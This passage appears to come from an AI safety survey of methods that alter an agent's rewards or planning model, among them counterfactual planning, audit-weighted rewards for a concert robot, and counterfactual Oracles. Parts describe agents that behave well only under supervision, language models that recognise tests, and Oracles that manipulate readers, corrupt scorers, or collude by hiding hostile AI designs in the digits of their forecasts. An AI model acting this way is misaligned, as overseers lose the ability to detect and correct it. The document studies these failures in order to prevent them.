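Giving more weight to heads also gives more weight to whatever makes heads likely. Before the witness's report, the reweighted agent would bet on coin A at nearly 2 to 1, because in most of the worlds where the toss lands heads, someone picked coin A. It then updates on the report in the ordinary way. The fixed-odds agent hardly reacts to the report, because it has to keep heads at 67%, and heads would be very unlikely with coin B. The cut-off agent believes the witness about the coin, but still acts as if either coin would land heads two times in three.

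Armstrong counts a goal as stable if the agent maximises expected utility for some probability distribution. The fixed-odds agent fails this test unless its ratio is zero or infinite, in which case it treats X as certain or impossible. Armstrong regards this as the main use for it. The cut-off agent passes until X has happened, after which the history before X no longer screens off new evidence. The designers can build the cut-off agent with accurate beliefs by dividing its utility in each world by the outcome's probability given the history, then doubling the result if the outcome was heads. This multiplies utility by 200 on heads and about 1 on tails for coin B, and by about 2 on heads and 100 on tails for coin A. The designers therefore need to know the chance of heads after every possible history, whereas for the reweighted agent they need only the number 2.

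On Christiano's question, Armstrong gives three possible reasons to leave the probabilities alone. An agent may use its probabilities for induction, false beliefs may interfere with an AI's self-improvement, and agents with standard probabilities may be easier to correct. For the reweighted agent, he grants that the difference is "arguably a matter of taste".

A reply under the post proposed an even simpler way to change the probabilities. To make the agent act as if X were certain, designers can have it condition on X, as it would after observing X. To double the odds of X, they can have it condition on a made-up signal that always appears if X is true and appears half the time if X is false. The agent already does this kind of calculation whenever it observes anything, so the change hardly complicates the design.

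### What difference is left

An ideal Bayesian reasoner makes the same choices, including choices about what to find out, whether its rewards are reweighted or its belief is altered. But only the reweighted agent has an accurate probability of heads, which other parts of the system, or people inspecting it, can use to predict what will happen or explain what happened.

Financial traders keep two sets of probabilities for a similar reason. *Utility functions and probabilities are entangled* explains that they often price products as if losses were more likely than they are, because this makes the mathematics easier. Traders call these adjusted probabilities Q and the real ones P. A trader can price an option with Q, but would want P to estimate how often the option will pay out.

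The agent may not report its accurate probability when asked, because it chooses its answer to maximise the weighted utility. Suppose it forecasts a fair coin under a scoring rule that normally gives honest forecasts the highest expected score. If the score counts double when the coin lands heads, the agent does best by announcing a 2/3 probability of heads. To get an honest 1/2, the designers must either read the probability directly or leave the reward for forecasts unweighted.

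The strongest reason for changing utilities is still that false beliefs are unstable in systems that are not ideal reasoners. Suppose designers write a 2/3 chance of heads into a system's forecast for each of a thousand tosses, and the coin lands heads 500 times. The system expected about 667, a shortfall of more than eleven standard deviations. If it adjusts its forecasts to fit what it sees, it will correct this one, since nothing marks the error as deliberate. Doubling the reward on heads causes no wrong forecasts, so the system has nothing to correct. Owain Evans, an AI safety researcher, similarly warns in the talk *Deluding AIs* that an AI might reason its way out of an implanted false belief.

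This argument depends on the system treating its beliefs and its goals differently. People mostly do, and *Why the beliefs/values dichotomy?* notes that we tend to think beliefs can be right or wrong but values can't, or not to the same degree. The textbook agent also keeps beliefs and goals separate, but whether training a neural network produces a similar separation is an empirical question.

### Planning in an edited world

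An agent can also plan differently while keeping both its beliefs and its utility function unchanged. In *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, Koen Holtman (2021) proposes that an agent learn an accurate model of the world and then plan in an edited copy of it. Holtman calls the edited copy the "planning world" and the world the agent acts in and learns from the "learning world."

At each step, the agent adds its latest observation to a record. A learning system turns this record into a function that predicts what will happen after any action. The agent then builds a planning world from that function and its current situation, finds the policy that would earn the most reward there, and takes the corresponding action in the learning world. An ordinary agent's planning world is as faithful a copy of the learning world as the learning system can make, while the designers of a counterfactual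 planner deliberately change the planning world.

Holtman's introductory example of such a change is a game in which a player adds the numbers on a green die and a red die. Editing the model to put a six on every side of the red die produces a second model, in which the score is always at least seven. The model of the real game and anything the agent has learned about real dice stay the same.

The counterfactual planner makes its edit after learning. It builds a new planning world at every step and makes the same edit each time, whereas a false prior is set before the evidence arrives, so the evidence can gradually correct it. Holtman judges the learning system only by how closely its predictions match the learning world, not by reward. More data makes those predictions more accurate but does not change the size of the edit.

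One of Holtman's agents has a stop button that works in the learning world but has no effect in the planning world. In its plans, the agent keeps working after someone presses the button, so it has no direct reason to prevent the press. Another agent takes its reward function from a terminal, where people can correct it. Without an edit to the planning world, this agent would type in a new reward function that gives a reward of 10 to the power of 10,000 instead of making ten paperclips in a step. In the edited planning world, rewards depend only on what the terminal shows now, so the agent gains nothing by typing. Holtman had earlier designed an agent that behaves in exactly the same way, using an indifference method that added a balancing term to the reward. The planning-world version is easier to understand because the diagram of the planning world shows directly that later changes at the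 terminal do not affect the reward.

Editing an agent's planning world and weighting its rewards can still lead to different choices when the condition has causes that the agent cares about. Suppose designers want the two-coin agent to act as if the toss will certainly land heads. If they make its utility constant on tails, it will also act as if the chance of coin A were 99%. If they instead edit the planning world so that either coin lands heads, it will leave the chance of coin A at 50%, as a cut-off agent with an unlimited weight would. In the claims office, the agent with constant utility and a planner whose edit only made an auditor open the claim, without changing the audit list, would both read the receipts. But the agent with constant utility would expect the next claim to be late, because claims on the list usually are, while the planner would correctly put the chance of that at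 about 11%.

The method needs a system that keeps its world model separate from its planning. Holtman says that designers can modify existing learning systems of this kind in a natural way. If a system learns what to do without such a model, designers could in theory reward it for doing whatever a counterfactual planner would do, but Holtman warns that training might take impractically long.

An accurate model also predicts the edit's consequences, which can be unwelcome. In Holtman's simulations of the agent with the terminal, the people in the planning world had no working terminal and ended up physically attacking the agent. The agent chooses its real actions by planning in that world, so it may prepare for an attack that nobody in the learning world has a reason to make.

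The learning system may also have little evidence about the edited world. Holtman describes an Oracle that plans as if its readers always see a blank screen. In the learning world they always see an answer, so the record contains no examples of what people do after seeing a blank screen. Armstrong and O'Rourke's Oracle gets such examples by occasionally hiding an answer at random. Holtman suggests that a more sophisticated learning system could instead use occasions when people received the answer to an unrelated question, since they would learn as little about the current question from that answer as from a blank screen.

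## An agent that acts as if it is being checked

Armstrong and O'Rourke's concert robot is simple enough that anyone can calculate the value of each of its choices, with and without the change to its reward. The model follows one guest at a time. Half the guests are adults. The robot sees only whether a guest looks adult, and appearance is a correct guide two times in three. It can give the guest a wristband, refuse one, or ask for ID, which always shows whether the guest is an adult. For 1% of guests, a human then checks the ID and corrects any mistake, taking the wristband from a minor or giving one to an adult. Later the robot works at the bar, where it decides whether to serve the guest a drink.

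The robot's reward has two parts. At the door, it loses 1 if a human catches a mistake of either kind. It also loses 1 for asking for ID, because its designers don't want it to hassle guests. At the bar, it gains 1 for serving someone with a wristband and loses 1 for serving someone without one.

### Why the robot gives everyone a wristband

Each part of the reward works well on its own. With only the door reward, the robot would judge guests by their looks. Giving a wristband to a guest who looks adult is a mistake one time in three, and a human catches one mistake in a hundred, so the expected loss is 1/300. The expected loss is 2/300 for refusing the same guest and 1 for asking for ID. With only the bar reward, the robot would serve exactly those guests who have wristbands.

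When the designers add the two parts together, every wristband becomes a future sale. Suppose the robot gives one to everybody. Half the guests are minors and humans check 1% of them, so humans catch a mistake with one guest in 200. The robot loses 1 and makes no sale to that guest, but it gains 1 from each of the other 199, so its average reward is 198/200, or 99/100. If it went by looks, half the guests would get wristbands and its average reward would be 1/2 − 1/300 = 149/300, about half as much.

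A bigger fine for mistakes would not make the robot decide by looks alone. Up to a fine of 249, it would still give everyone a wristband. Above that, it would ask young-looking guests for ID instead of refusing them, because it would also be fined heavily for refusing an adult by mistake.

### Counting only the guests a human checks

The designers can instead set the whole reward to zero whenever no human checks the guest. This is effective disbelief with a constant of zero, and the robot treats "nobody checks" as impossible. Armstrong and O'Rourke's Proposition 14 shows that the robot then gives wristbands and drinks only to guests it believes are adults.

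Suppose a guest looks adult and a human is going to check. If the robot gives a wristband, two times in three the guest is an adult, keeps it and buys a drink, which earns the robot 1. One time in three the guest is a minor, the human takes the wristband away, and the robot loses 1. So giving a wristband is worth 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3 on average. If the robot refuses an adult, it loses 1 for the mistake, but the human hands over a wristband and the robot earns 1 when the guest buys a drink. If it refuses a minor, it gains and loses nothing. Refusing is therefore worth 0. If the robot asks for ID, it loses 1 and makes a sale two times in three, so asking is worth −1 + 2/3 = −1/3.

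| | Give a wristband | Refuse | Ask for ID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks adult, plain reward | 0.993 | 0 | −1/3 |
| Looks adult, only checked guests count | 1/3 | 0 | −1/3 |
| Looks young, plain reward | 0.987 | 0 | −2/3 |
| Looks young, only checked guests count | −1/3 | 0 | −2/3 |

The change affects only the value of giving a wristband. For a guest who looks young, that value falls from nearly 1 to −1/3, so the robot refuses. The figures for checked guests assume that a check happens. The robot still believes the chance of a check is 1%, so it expects a hundredth of each figure, but scaling them all equally doesn't change how its choices rank.

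The proof of Proposition 14 reaches the same order in a different way. If a human checks, every adult ends up with a wristband and every minor without one, whatever the robot did at the door. The robot's choice there can't change how many drinks it sells to checked guests, so only the penalties matter. The proof compares an expected loss of 1/100 for asking with 1/300 for going by looks. These losses agree with the table. A guest who looks adult brings in 2/3 at the bar on average if a human checks. Subtracting a loss of 1/3 for giving a wristband, 2/3 for refusing or 1 for asking gives 1/3, 0 and −1/3 respectively.

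Among 300 guests, the robot with the plain reward gives wristbands to all 150 minors, and humans take back one or two. The robot whose reward counts only checked guests gives wristbands to about 50 minors and refuses about 50 adults, and humans correct about one of those 100 mistakes. If humans checked everyone, the robot would make the same mistakes, but humans would correct them all. Changing the reward gives the robot the motives it would have if everyone were checked, but humans still correct only the mistakes they check.

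Designers who wanted fewer mistakes could reduce the penalty for asking for ID. If the penalty were below 1/3, the robot that counts only checked guests would ask everybody, because the penalty would be smaller than the expected loss from a mistake. The robot with the plain reward wouldn't ask even if there were no penalty, since it would lose its sales to minors.

A finite weight on the checked worlds also works if it is large enough. If the robot gives a wristband to a young-looking guest, it gains 1 if nobody checks and loses 1/3 on average if somebody does, so it refuses only if its as-if probability of a check is above 75%. If humans check 1% of guests, the weight must be more than 297. A weight of 300 makes the robot judge guests by their looks, while a fine of 300 makes it ask young-looking guests for ID. The weight multiplies all the rewards when a human checks, including what the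 robot loses by asking and the reward for the sale to an adult it wrongly refused, while the fine changes only the penalty.

### What the robot must not find out

The robot must have no influence over which guests humans check. To show that their model meets this requirement, Armstrong and O'Rourke rewrite it so that a hidden draw picks 1% of guests before the robot acts. If the humans instead checked guests the robot seemed to have treated oddly, the robot could attract or avoid checks, and it would need one of the other rewards Armstrong and O'Rourke designed.

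While the robot still has a choice to make about a guest, it also must not learn that the guest will go unchecked. In the model, the robot finds out about a check only when a human corrects it. If a guest walks away with the wristband the robot gave, either nobody checked or the guest is an adult. The robot can't tell which, so it never becomes certain that nobody checked.

Suppose instead that an inspector stood beside the robot for every guest who was going to be checked. Whenever the inspector was away, the robot's reward would be zero whatever it did. It would have no reason either to sell drinks to minors or to refuse them, so its behavior would depend on how it broke ties. A trained system might keep the habits it formed under inspection, but nothing in its reward would make it do so. A robot with a finite weight would immediately return to giving everyone a wristband, because all the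 worlds it still considered possible would have the same weight.

The check has to stay hidden until the robot has taken its last action. If a screen behind the bar listed the guests whom humans had checked, the robot would still judge guests by their looks at the door, but at the bar it would have no reason to refuse a drink to anyone missing from the list, with or without a wristband.

Inconclusive clues matter only if the weight is finite, as with the claims that arrived on time. At a weight of 300, just above the minimum, a clue that made a check 2% less likely would be enough for the robot to give a young-looking guest a wristband.

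The robot might also find an action whose effects depend on whether a human checks. For example, it could give minors a loose wristband and tell them to slip it off if a human came over. A robot with a finite weight would gain from this trick, since it would keep the sales to unchecked minors and avoid the penalties. If the reward were constant in the unchecked worlds, the trick would not change the robot's reward.

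### The absent supervisor

In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) tested what learning agents do when they can see whether anyone is watching. They called the problem the "absent supervisor" and compared it to the scandal over diesel cars that ran differently during emissions tests.

In the test, an agent walks across a small grid to a goal. It gains 50 points for arriving and loses 1 for every step. The short path crosses a yellow tile, and the agent loses 30 points for stepping on it, but only if a supervisor is present. Each episode has a 50% chance of starting with the supervisor present, and the agent can see whether it is. The designers want the agent to take the long path every time, so they keep a hidden score that subtracts 30 points for the yellow tile whether or not the supervisor is there.

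*Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (Gallego, 2026) gives the totals for each path. The long path takes nine steps and earns 41 on both the visible reward and the hidden score. When the supervisor is away, the short path earns 47 on the visible reward but only 17 on the hidden score. An agent that takes the short path only when the supervisor is away therefore averages 44 on the visible reward and 29 on the hidden score.

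Leike and colleagues trained two standard learning algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps each with 20 random seeds, and dropped the worst quarter of the runs. Both learned to take the short path when the supervisor was absent. The researchers had expected this, because the agents were maximising the reward they were given and neither algorithm had a way to deal with the problem.

Weighting the supervised episodes would not have helped. An agent that sees an empty supervisor's chair knows the episode is unsupervised, and the short path still earns 6 more than the long one there. Making the reward constant in unsupervised episodes would remove the incentive to take the short path, but would leave the agent with no reason to choose one path over the other.

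Hiding the supervisor would have been enough to make the agent take the long path, without any weighting. If the agent knew only that the chance of supervision was 50%, the short path would be worth 47 − 15 = 32 on average, less than the 41 for the long path. Weighting becomes useful when supervision is both hidden and rare. If a hidden supervisor were present in 1% of episodes, the short path would be worth 46.7 on average, and the supervised episodes would need a weight of about 25 to make the agent take the long path.

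Leike and colleagues similarly proposed a supervisor that carries out random inspections, and mentioned the panopticon, Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison whose inmates always feel watched. They also suggested penalising an agent according to how much its actions reveal about whether the supervisor is present. That penalty could apply even when the agent can see the supervisor, but the designers would need to observe its actions in unsupervised episodes to calculate it.

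In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) gave four language models a text version of the test without describing the rewards. The models took the short path whether or not the supervisor was present. GPT-5-mini, for example, averaged 28.09 on the visible reward and 13.39 on the hidden score. An agent that crossed the yellow tile every time would have much the same gap, with averages of 32 and 17, so the gap doesn't show that the models were taking advantage of the supervisor's absence.

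They then trained smaller models on the visible reward. The largest, with 14 billion parameters, reached about 40 on the visible reward and 25 on the hidden score. An agent that always crossed the tile could average only 32 on the visible reward, so this model had probably learned to behave better when the supervisor was there.

Gallego tried a different remedy with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. The models received a one-bit warning whenever they crossed the tile unsupervised, and after each round they wrote themselves new rules. Gemini's median hidden score rose to 41 and Claude's to 25, compared with 17 for both with a fixed prompt and no warnings. The method works by adding supervision to the unsupervised episodes, which weighting is meant to avoid.

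### Whether language models can tell a test from real use

Recent language models often recognise tests. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models a mix of transcripts from tests and real use, and asked them which were which. The models' AUROC scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where guessing would score 0.5. AUROC is roughly the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. The newest model from each of the three closed-source developers scored higher than that developer's older ones.

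The researchers treat these scores as an upper bound on how well a model would detect a test unprompted, because they asked the models directly. But the difference between test prompts and real ones is also present in models' internal activations. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple classifier could use these activations to separate the two in each of six open-weight models, with an AUROC above 0.7.

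Recognising a test doesn't always change what a model does. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) distinguishes recognising a test from behaving differently in one, and cites work by Sheshadri and colleagues in which only five of 25 models had a compliance gap of more than 1 percent. Designers still can't assume that good conduct in tests will carry over to real use, because a model that can recognise a test can behave differently in one.

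These studies compare real use with artificial tests, whereas the humans at the concert check a random sample of real guests. If an auditor picks a real case at random after the agent has finished with it, the agent cannot tell beforehand from the case whether it will be checked. Designers who weight rewards can therefore keep checked and unchecked cases alike by sampling from the agent's ordinary work. If they gave rewards only in artificial tests, a model that recognised real use would be in the same position as the robot whose inspector had gone home.

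### Testing an AI that acts as if nobody could catch it

Armstrong also proposed the reverse arrangement, in which an AI acts as if its actions were undetectable while its testers watch. *The Ultimate Testing Grounds*, a post from October 2015, compares this with setting a trap, such as an internet cable that seems unmonitored and that the AI isn't supposed to use. Testers have to build the trap, put it within the AI's reach and mislead the AI about what it is. Armstrong's method requires only a precise description of the situation, and the AI can know that it is being tested.

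*Ask and ye shall be answered*, a post from the previous month, gives the method. Suppose the testers want to know whether the concert robot would like the venue's cameras to fail. They choose an event that it can't influence, such as a power cut that takes the cameras down tonight. They have isolated the robot from the outside world, and it outputs a single bit, 1 for a power cut and 0 for none. Very rarely, a random process erases the bit before anyone can read it.

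The designers then change the robot's utility so that it acts as if it were certain that the bit matches what happens to the power and that the process erases the bit. The robot therefore chooses as though it could cause a power cut without anybody knowing. The designers also subtract an amount *c* from its utility if it outputs 1, so it outputs 1 only if a power cut would raise its expected utility by more than *c*. In fact the process almost never erases the bit, so the testers can almost always read it.

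The robot controls the bit, so it partly controls whether the bit matches the event. Assigning a constant utility to the mismatched worlds could therefore give it a reason to seek or avoid them. Armstrong (2015), in *Optimiser to Oracle*, instead gives each mismatched world the utility it would have had if the event had matched the bit.

Armstrong thought testers could use this to find out what an AI would do with a nuclear arsenal or an unrestricted DNA synthesiser, or whether it would sabotage the creation of other AIs. He wrote that testing can't be the only method of control, but that this kind would be effective at catching bad AIs.

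A commenter objected that an AI asked what it would do in some situation might realise that the situation could be a test, give the answer its testers wanted, and wait for a real opportunity. The commenter suggested asking about events outside the AI's control, as in the power-cut example. A reply pointed out that the modified AI cares only about the very rare worlds in which nobody reads its output, so it would gain nothing by looking safe.

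The commenter answered that the AI that might really launch missiles is an unmodified one, which still has a reason to pass the test. The testers can therefore learn which outcomes the AI's original utility function favours, but they can't infer from this how an unmodified AI would behave when it suspected a test. The commenter also warned that some answers would be dangerous to read in detail, such as an AI's rewrite of a world leader's speech.

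## An agent that acts as if its message will not be read

Suppose a toy company asks an Oracle, an AI that only answers questions, to forecast next month's sales. If nobody reads the forecast, the company will sell 100 toys. If the company publishes a forecast of *f*, shops will adjust their orders and it will sell 60 + 0.5*f* toys. An Oracle that is rewarded for matching sales after publication needs *f* to equal 60 + 0.5*f*, so it forecasts 120 and the company sells 120 toys.

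The forecast is accurate only because the shops acted on it. Here 120 is the only figure that comes true once published, but other questions have several self-fulfilling answers. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, imagines a founder who asks how likely their startup is to succeed, when investors will also read the answer. Forecasts of 10% and 90% would both come true, and so would 80%, though only precariously. By choosing one of these answers, the Oracle also determines how likely the startup is to succeed.

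An Oracle that is scored on accuracy has a reason to prefer whichever outcome is easiest to predict. Rubi and Johannes warn in *Underspecification of Oracle AI* that the most predictable worlds may be ones where humans are dead or under a hostile AI's control. Armstrong simulated a mild version of the problem. An Oracle could forecast any number from −5 to 5, and the number it had to predict depended on its forecast. He made forecasts very close to 2.5 perfectly accurate, to represent answers that trick people or hack the setup. One Oracle tried 101 evenly spaced forecasts, then gave the most accurate one, 2.5, for the rest of the run.

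### Rewarding only the erased answers

The counterfactual Oracle, which Armstrong and O'Rourke designed to remove this incentive, works as follows.

1. Someone asks for the value of a quantity F, such as next month's sales.
2. The Oracle writes an answer, *o*.
3. A random process decides whether to erase the answer, say one time in a hundred.
4. If the answer survives, the Oracle receives a reward of zero and shuts down. Only then do people read the answer.
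5. If the process erases the answer, no human ever sees it. An automatic system keeps a copy, waits for the sales figures and rewards the Oracle according to how close it came.

The reward is therefore I × S(F, *o*), where I is 1 if the process erases the answer and 0 otherwise. S is a proper scoring rule, meaning one whose expected value is highest when *o* equals the expected value of F. A common example is −(F − *o*)², the squared error with a minus sign. If E stands for erasure, the Oracle's expected reward is

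P(E) × (expected value of S(F, *o*) given E)

Nobody reads an erased answer, so F doesn't depend on *o* when the answer is erased. The best answer is the expected value of F given E, which is 100 toys. Forecasting 120 instead would lower the Oracle's average reward by 0.01 × 20² = 4 points, and the Oracle would get no reward in the worlds where that forecast comes true.

This is effective disbelief applied to the event "someone reads the answer", with a constant of zero.

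In Armstrong and O'Rourke's worst-case model, the Oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, at least one of its possible answers would persuade people to release it, and a released Oracle can give itself the maximum reward. Giving the persuasive answer still gains it nothing, because the Oracle can no longer earn a reward by the time people read the answer, and nobody is persuaded if the process erases it.

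The same method can handle more complicated questions. For any strictly convex function *g* with derivative *g*′, the formula

S(F, *o*) = *g*(*o*) + (F − *o*)*g*′(*o*)

is a proper scoring rule. An honest answer *m* has an expected score of *g*(*m*). Suppose the company asks which toy will sell best and how likely that is, and the automatic system scores the stated probability against whether the named toy wins. If *g* is also increasing, the Oracle does best by naming the toy with the highest chance and giving its true probability. The company can put many questions to it at once by adding up the scores, provided one draw decides whether to erase all the answers.

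### The error in a published forecast

When the company publishes the forecast of 100, it sells 110 toys. The forecast is ten too low because the Oracle predicted sales for a month in which nobody saw the forecast. Publishing a corrected figure of 110 would raise sales to 115, and further corrections would bring sales closer to 120.

Armstrong and O'Rourke demonstrated the error with a neural network that forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. When the forecast was erased, the companies made profits of 25, 24 and so on down to 0. When it was published, a company made 70% of that profit plus 60% of the forecast. The network had a single hidden layer of 128 neurons and learned only from erased forecasts. Its error on those fell to zero, but each published forecast was then too low by 30% of its own value. For the most profitable company, the network would have forecast 25 when the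 actual profit was 32.5.

In Armstrong's simulation, a counterfactual Oracle whose answer had a one-in-ten chance of erasure quickly settled on the correct forecast for erased turns and ignored the loophole at 2.5. Neither this result nor the neural network's is much evidence about a capable system looking for a way to manipulate people. Armstrong's counterfactual Oracle only averaged the outcomes of erased turns, while the Oracle that found the loophole searched for the best forecast. The neural network learned only from erased forecasts.

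People sometimes want the error. Holtman notes that someone who asks an Oracle about future risks hopes people will act on the answer and so make it false. For example, a council deciding whether to install traffic lights at a junction could ask a counterfactual Oracle about accidents there. The Oracle would forecast how many will happen if nobody reads its warning, which is what the council needs to know.

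If the company needs the sales figure it will actually see, it could use Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the low-bandwidth Oracle. People always read this Oracle's answer, but it must choose from a short list of answers that the designers consider safe. If the list included 100 and 120, it would choose 120. The short list makes the Oracle less able to manipulate readers, but does not stop it from making its forecast come true.

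### An erasure that changes the future but not the past

The designers have to choose carefully what causes an erasure. Suppose the company relied on power cuts instead of the random draw to keep some forecasts unread. If storms caused half the power cuts and the company sold only 40 toys in stormy months, the Oracle would forecast 70, the average of 40 and 100. That would be right for months with power cuts, but the company wants to know about ordinary months. The agent that bet on coin A because its utility counted double on heads also reasoned from an event to its likely causes.

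Armstrong requires that assuming nobody reads the message barely changes the probabilities of earlier events. The probabilities of later events can change, and usually should, because unread messages have different effects from read ones. His Kennedy agent, by contrast, ended up wrong only about the past.

A truly random event meets the requirement, and so does a chaotic one whose result the Oracle can't work out. Armstrong's example is a signal travelling down a wire through a noisy gas. The signal almost always gets through, but there is a minute chance that the gas molecules will move in a way that replaces it with a random signal. He called this a "thermodynamic miracle" and assumed the AI could not cause one or make one more likely.

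In his version, the wire leads to a second AI, which turns on only if it receives a particular 100-bit code. The designers send the code, but they give the first AI the same utility in every world without a miracle. If a miracle happens, the wire outputs 100 random bits, which match the code with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰, about one in 10³⁰. The first AI therefore acts as if the second will stay off, though it expects the code to arrive. For an Oracle, the code could unlock the screen that displays its answer. The Oracle would then write as if the screen will stay locked, though people would read nearly every answer. How it behaves after that is a separate problem.

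Armstrong added that designers must think about how people would react to a real miracle, because the AI will plan for that reaction. If engineers would respond to a locked screen by entering the building to search the computers, the Oracle would write its answer with them in mind.

He also described a purely computational version. A program predicts the probability the AI will give each possible 100-digit code, and sends the code with the lowest probability. If several codes tie, it sends the first in numerical order. Raising the probability of any code makes the program less likely to send it, so the AI seems forced to give them all the same probability. The designers know that the code will then be a hundred zeros, but the AI can't act on this. Armstrong trusted the wire more, because he was less sure that limits on an AI's computation would hold.

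With the wire, an Oracle could not learn from rewards, because miracles are so rare that it would never receive a score. It would need accurate beliefs and a suitable utility function from the start. An Oracle with an erasure rate of 1% can learn, though slowly, since a thousand scored answers would take about a hundred thousand questions.

The discussion under *Problems with Counterfactual Oracles* raised two difficulties with learning this way. One commenter worried that the long run of zero rewards for published answers would mislead the Oracle so badly that it never learned. Another suggested skipping the learning step for those answers, and the first agreed that this would work. The other difficulty is that people read 99% of the answers even while the Oracle is still guessing, so they might happen to read a dangerous one. Someone replied that the probability of this is close to zero,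 and training the Oracle first on past data would reduce the guessing.

The designers may not need a reward. Christiano asked whether a simple sequence predictor, a system that learns to continue a series of observations, could replace the reward-seeking Oracle. Armstrong (2019), in *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions*, answered that it could, and that it would still predict what happens in the world where nobody reads its predictions.

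### Who counts as a reader

The argument fails if anyone can see the answer before it is erased. Suppose a technician reads the Oracle's output on its way to the random process and tells the shops. Sales then depend on the forecast even when it is erased. If the shops learned of half the erased forecasts and reacted as they would to published ones, the forecast with the smallest expected squared error would be 104. A more capable Oracle would also have a reason to manipulate the technician.

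The designers therefore have to erase the message before the first reader can see it, and end the episode before the second reader can. In the comments on *Oracle paper*, a commenter suggested that the Oracle could give a manipulative answer every time, since a person would eventually read one and release it. The reply was that each question is a separate episode, and the Oracle cares only about its reward in the current one, which ends before anyone reads the answer. The commenter asked whether this simply assumed that the AI would "play nice". Armstrong answered that designers give the Oracle its reward function and can limit it to one episode. This answers the objection for an agent that maximises the reward function it is given, but a trained system may end up caring about something else.

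The automatic scorer also receives the answer. In the discussion of *Problems with Counterfactual Oracles*, a critic pointed out that an Oracle might find an answer that corrupts the scoring machine, and nobody would notice because nobody is allowed to look. The suggested defence was to collect the true sales figure first, then compare the answer with it using a calculation too simple to hack. This works well for numbers but is harder for a long written answer.

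People can also undo an erasure by asking again. Suppose the company consults a second Oracle whenever the first answer is erased, and publishes the second forecast. If that forecast is 100, sales will be 110, so the first Oracle's best forecast is 110. If the company keeps asking identical Oracles until an answer is not erased, each Oracle has to predict the effect of a later forecast that matches its own. They all forecast 120, the self-fulfilling figure that the design was meant to avoid.

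Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore tell users never to repeat a question after an erasure. Rubi and Johannes doubt that this would be easy, because people who want an answer will rephrase the question or split it into parts. The answers to different questions can also be logically connected, so even users who try to obey the rule might recover the erased information.

One commenter on *Oracle paper* proposed an Oracle that assumes people will ignore all its future answers as well as the current one. Armstrong preferred to limit repeated questions. The proposed Oracle would base every answer on a world in which all its earlier answers had gone unread and the person asking had probably become frustrated enough to behave oddly.

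### Several Oracles at once

Even if every company follows the rules, there may be more than one Oracle. Rubi and Johannes imagine OpenAI and DeepMind each asking a counterfactual Oracle about semiconductor prices. Each Oracle assumes that nobody will read its own answer but expects people to read the other's.

Suppose the toy company has a rival forecaster, each forecaster's Oracle has a separate 1% chance of having its answer erased, and shops react to a single published forecast as before. When the first Oracle's answer is erased, the second's almost always survives, so the first should forecast slightly less than 60 plus half of the second's figure. The same holds for the second, so both forecast about 119.6, even though neither is trying to influence anyone. If the companies used the same random draw to erase both answers together, each Oracle would forecast 100 again.

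*Breaking Oracles* (Armstrong, 2019) describes how two Oracles could collude on purpose. Each includes in its message the design of a hostile AI that would give the other Oracle the maximum reward. They could hide the designs in the last digits of their forecasts with little loss of accuracy. When the first Oracle's answer disappears, there is a 99% chance that people read the second Oracle's answer. If people then build the hostile AI it describes, that AI rewards the first Oracle. The Oracles don't need to communicate if each expects the other to reason as it does, and to keep the bargain only with an Oracle that would also keep it. Decision theorists call such reasoning superrational, and call a bargain between agents that cannot influence each other acausal trade. Armstrong thought that whether superrational Oracles colluded would depend on their decision theories, their incentives and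 the security around them.

He had already proposed a way to stop acausal trade. In *Acausal trade barriers*, an agent called Clippy wants paperclips and another called Stapley wants staples. Each can make either one of the item it wants or ten of the item the other wants. They never meet, but they reason identically, so both make ten of the other's item. Armstrong then changes Clippy's utility from *p*, the number of paperclips, to

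*p*′ = *p* − E(*p* | not-X)

where X is the almost certain event that Clippy gets switched on. The subtracted term is the number of paperclips to expect if Clippy had never been switched on. Stapley's utility changes in the same way.

| | Each makes ten for the other | Each makes one for itself |
|---|---|---|
| Paperclips if Clippy is switched on | 10 | 1 |
| Paperclips if Clippy never is | 10 | 0 |
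| Clippy's new utility | 0 | 1 |

Stapley cannot know whether Clippy exists, so it makes ten paperclips in either case and Clippy gets no credit for them. Both agents now prefer to make their own item. A reader objected that anyone can stop agents from cooperating by changing the reward for it. The reply was that the formula removes whatever an agent gains from this kind of trade, and the designers don't need to know what that gain is.

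But the barrier does not work for the two Oracles, as Armstrong acknowledged. The hostile AI could probably see what both had done. If one Oracle had never been switched on, the AI would see that the Oracle had not kept its side of the bargain and would give it nothing. In the same way, if Stapley could check whether Clippy was on before making any paperclips, the middle row of the first column would be 0 instead of 10. Trading would then be worth 10 to Clippy, and its new utility would not discourage it from trading.

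Designing an Oracle to consider only what its own answer causes would not be enough either. Two such Oracles wouldn't collude, but one might face a superrational Oracle that had committed to the hostile message. The hostile AI would then exist in most of the worlds where the first Oracle earns rewards, and could control the sales figures so that only a matching hostile message scored well.

Armstrong next proposed an Oracle that reasons in two steps. It first works out what every other agent would do if its own answer were a fixed default, such as a blank page. It then treats their behaviour as settled and chooses its best answer. A blank page offers the other Oracle nothing in exchange for a hostile message, so the other Oracle answers honestly, and so does the first. The other Oracle could try to defeat this by pretending that it always sends the hostile message, and the first would have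 to see through the pretence. Armstrong also warned that such an agent would try to design a successor that reasoned differently, so its designers would have to preserve the two-step reasoning.

Oracles used at different times can form a chain. In Armstrong's 2019 competition, *Contest*, one entrant suggested asking an Oracle to predict the most useful message that its users would send themselves from a week in the future. The users could relay messages from further ahead by having each future self consult another Oracle, but the entrant advised against it because a hostile AI that appeared anywhere along the chain could write the message that the others passed back. To prevent this, participants in the discussion settled on a rule that users who lose an answer from an Oracle that looks a week ahead should stop using such Oracles for a week.

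### Uses since 2019

Armstrong offered $1,000 in the competition for questions that would be both safe and useful. Such questions are hard to find because an Oracle can learn to answer a question only if the automatic system can score the answer after an erasure. If the question is whether a medical treatment works, for example, doctors have to test the treatment whenever the answer is erased. Armstrong's own example was a funder choosing among a million research projects. The funder promises that, if the answer is erased, it will pick two teams at random, fund both for a year and compare the results. It then asks the Oracle which team would most consistently beat the others.

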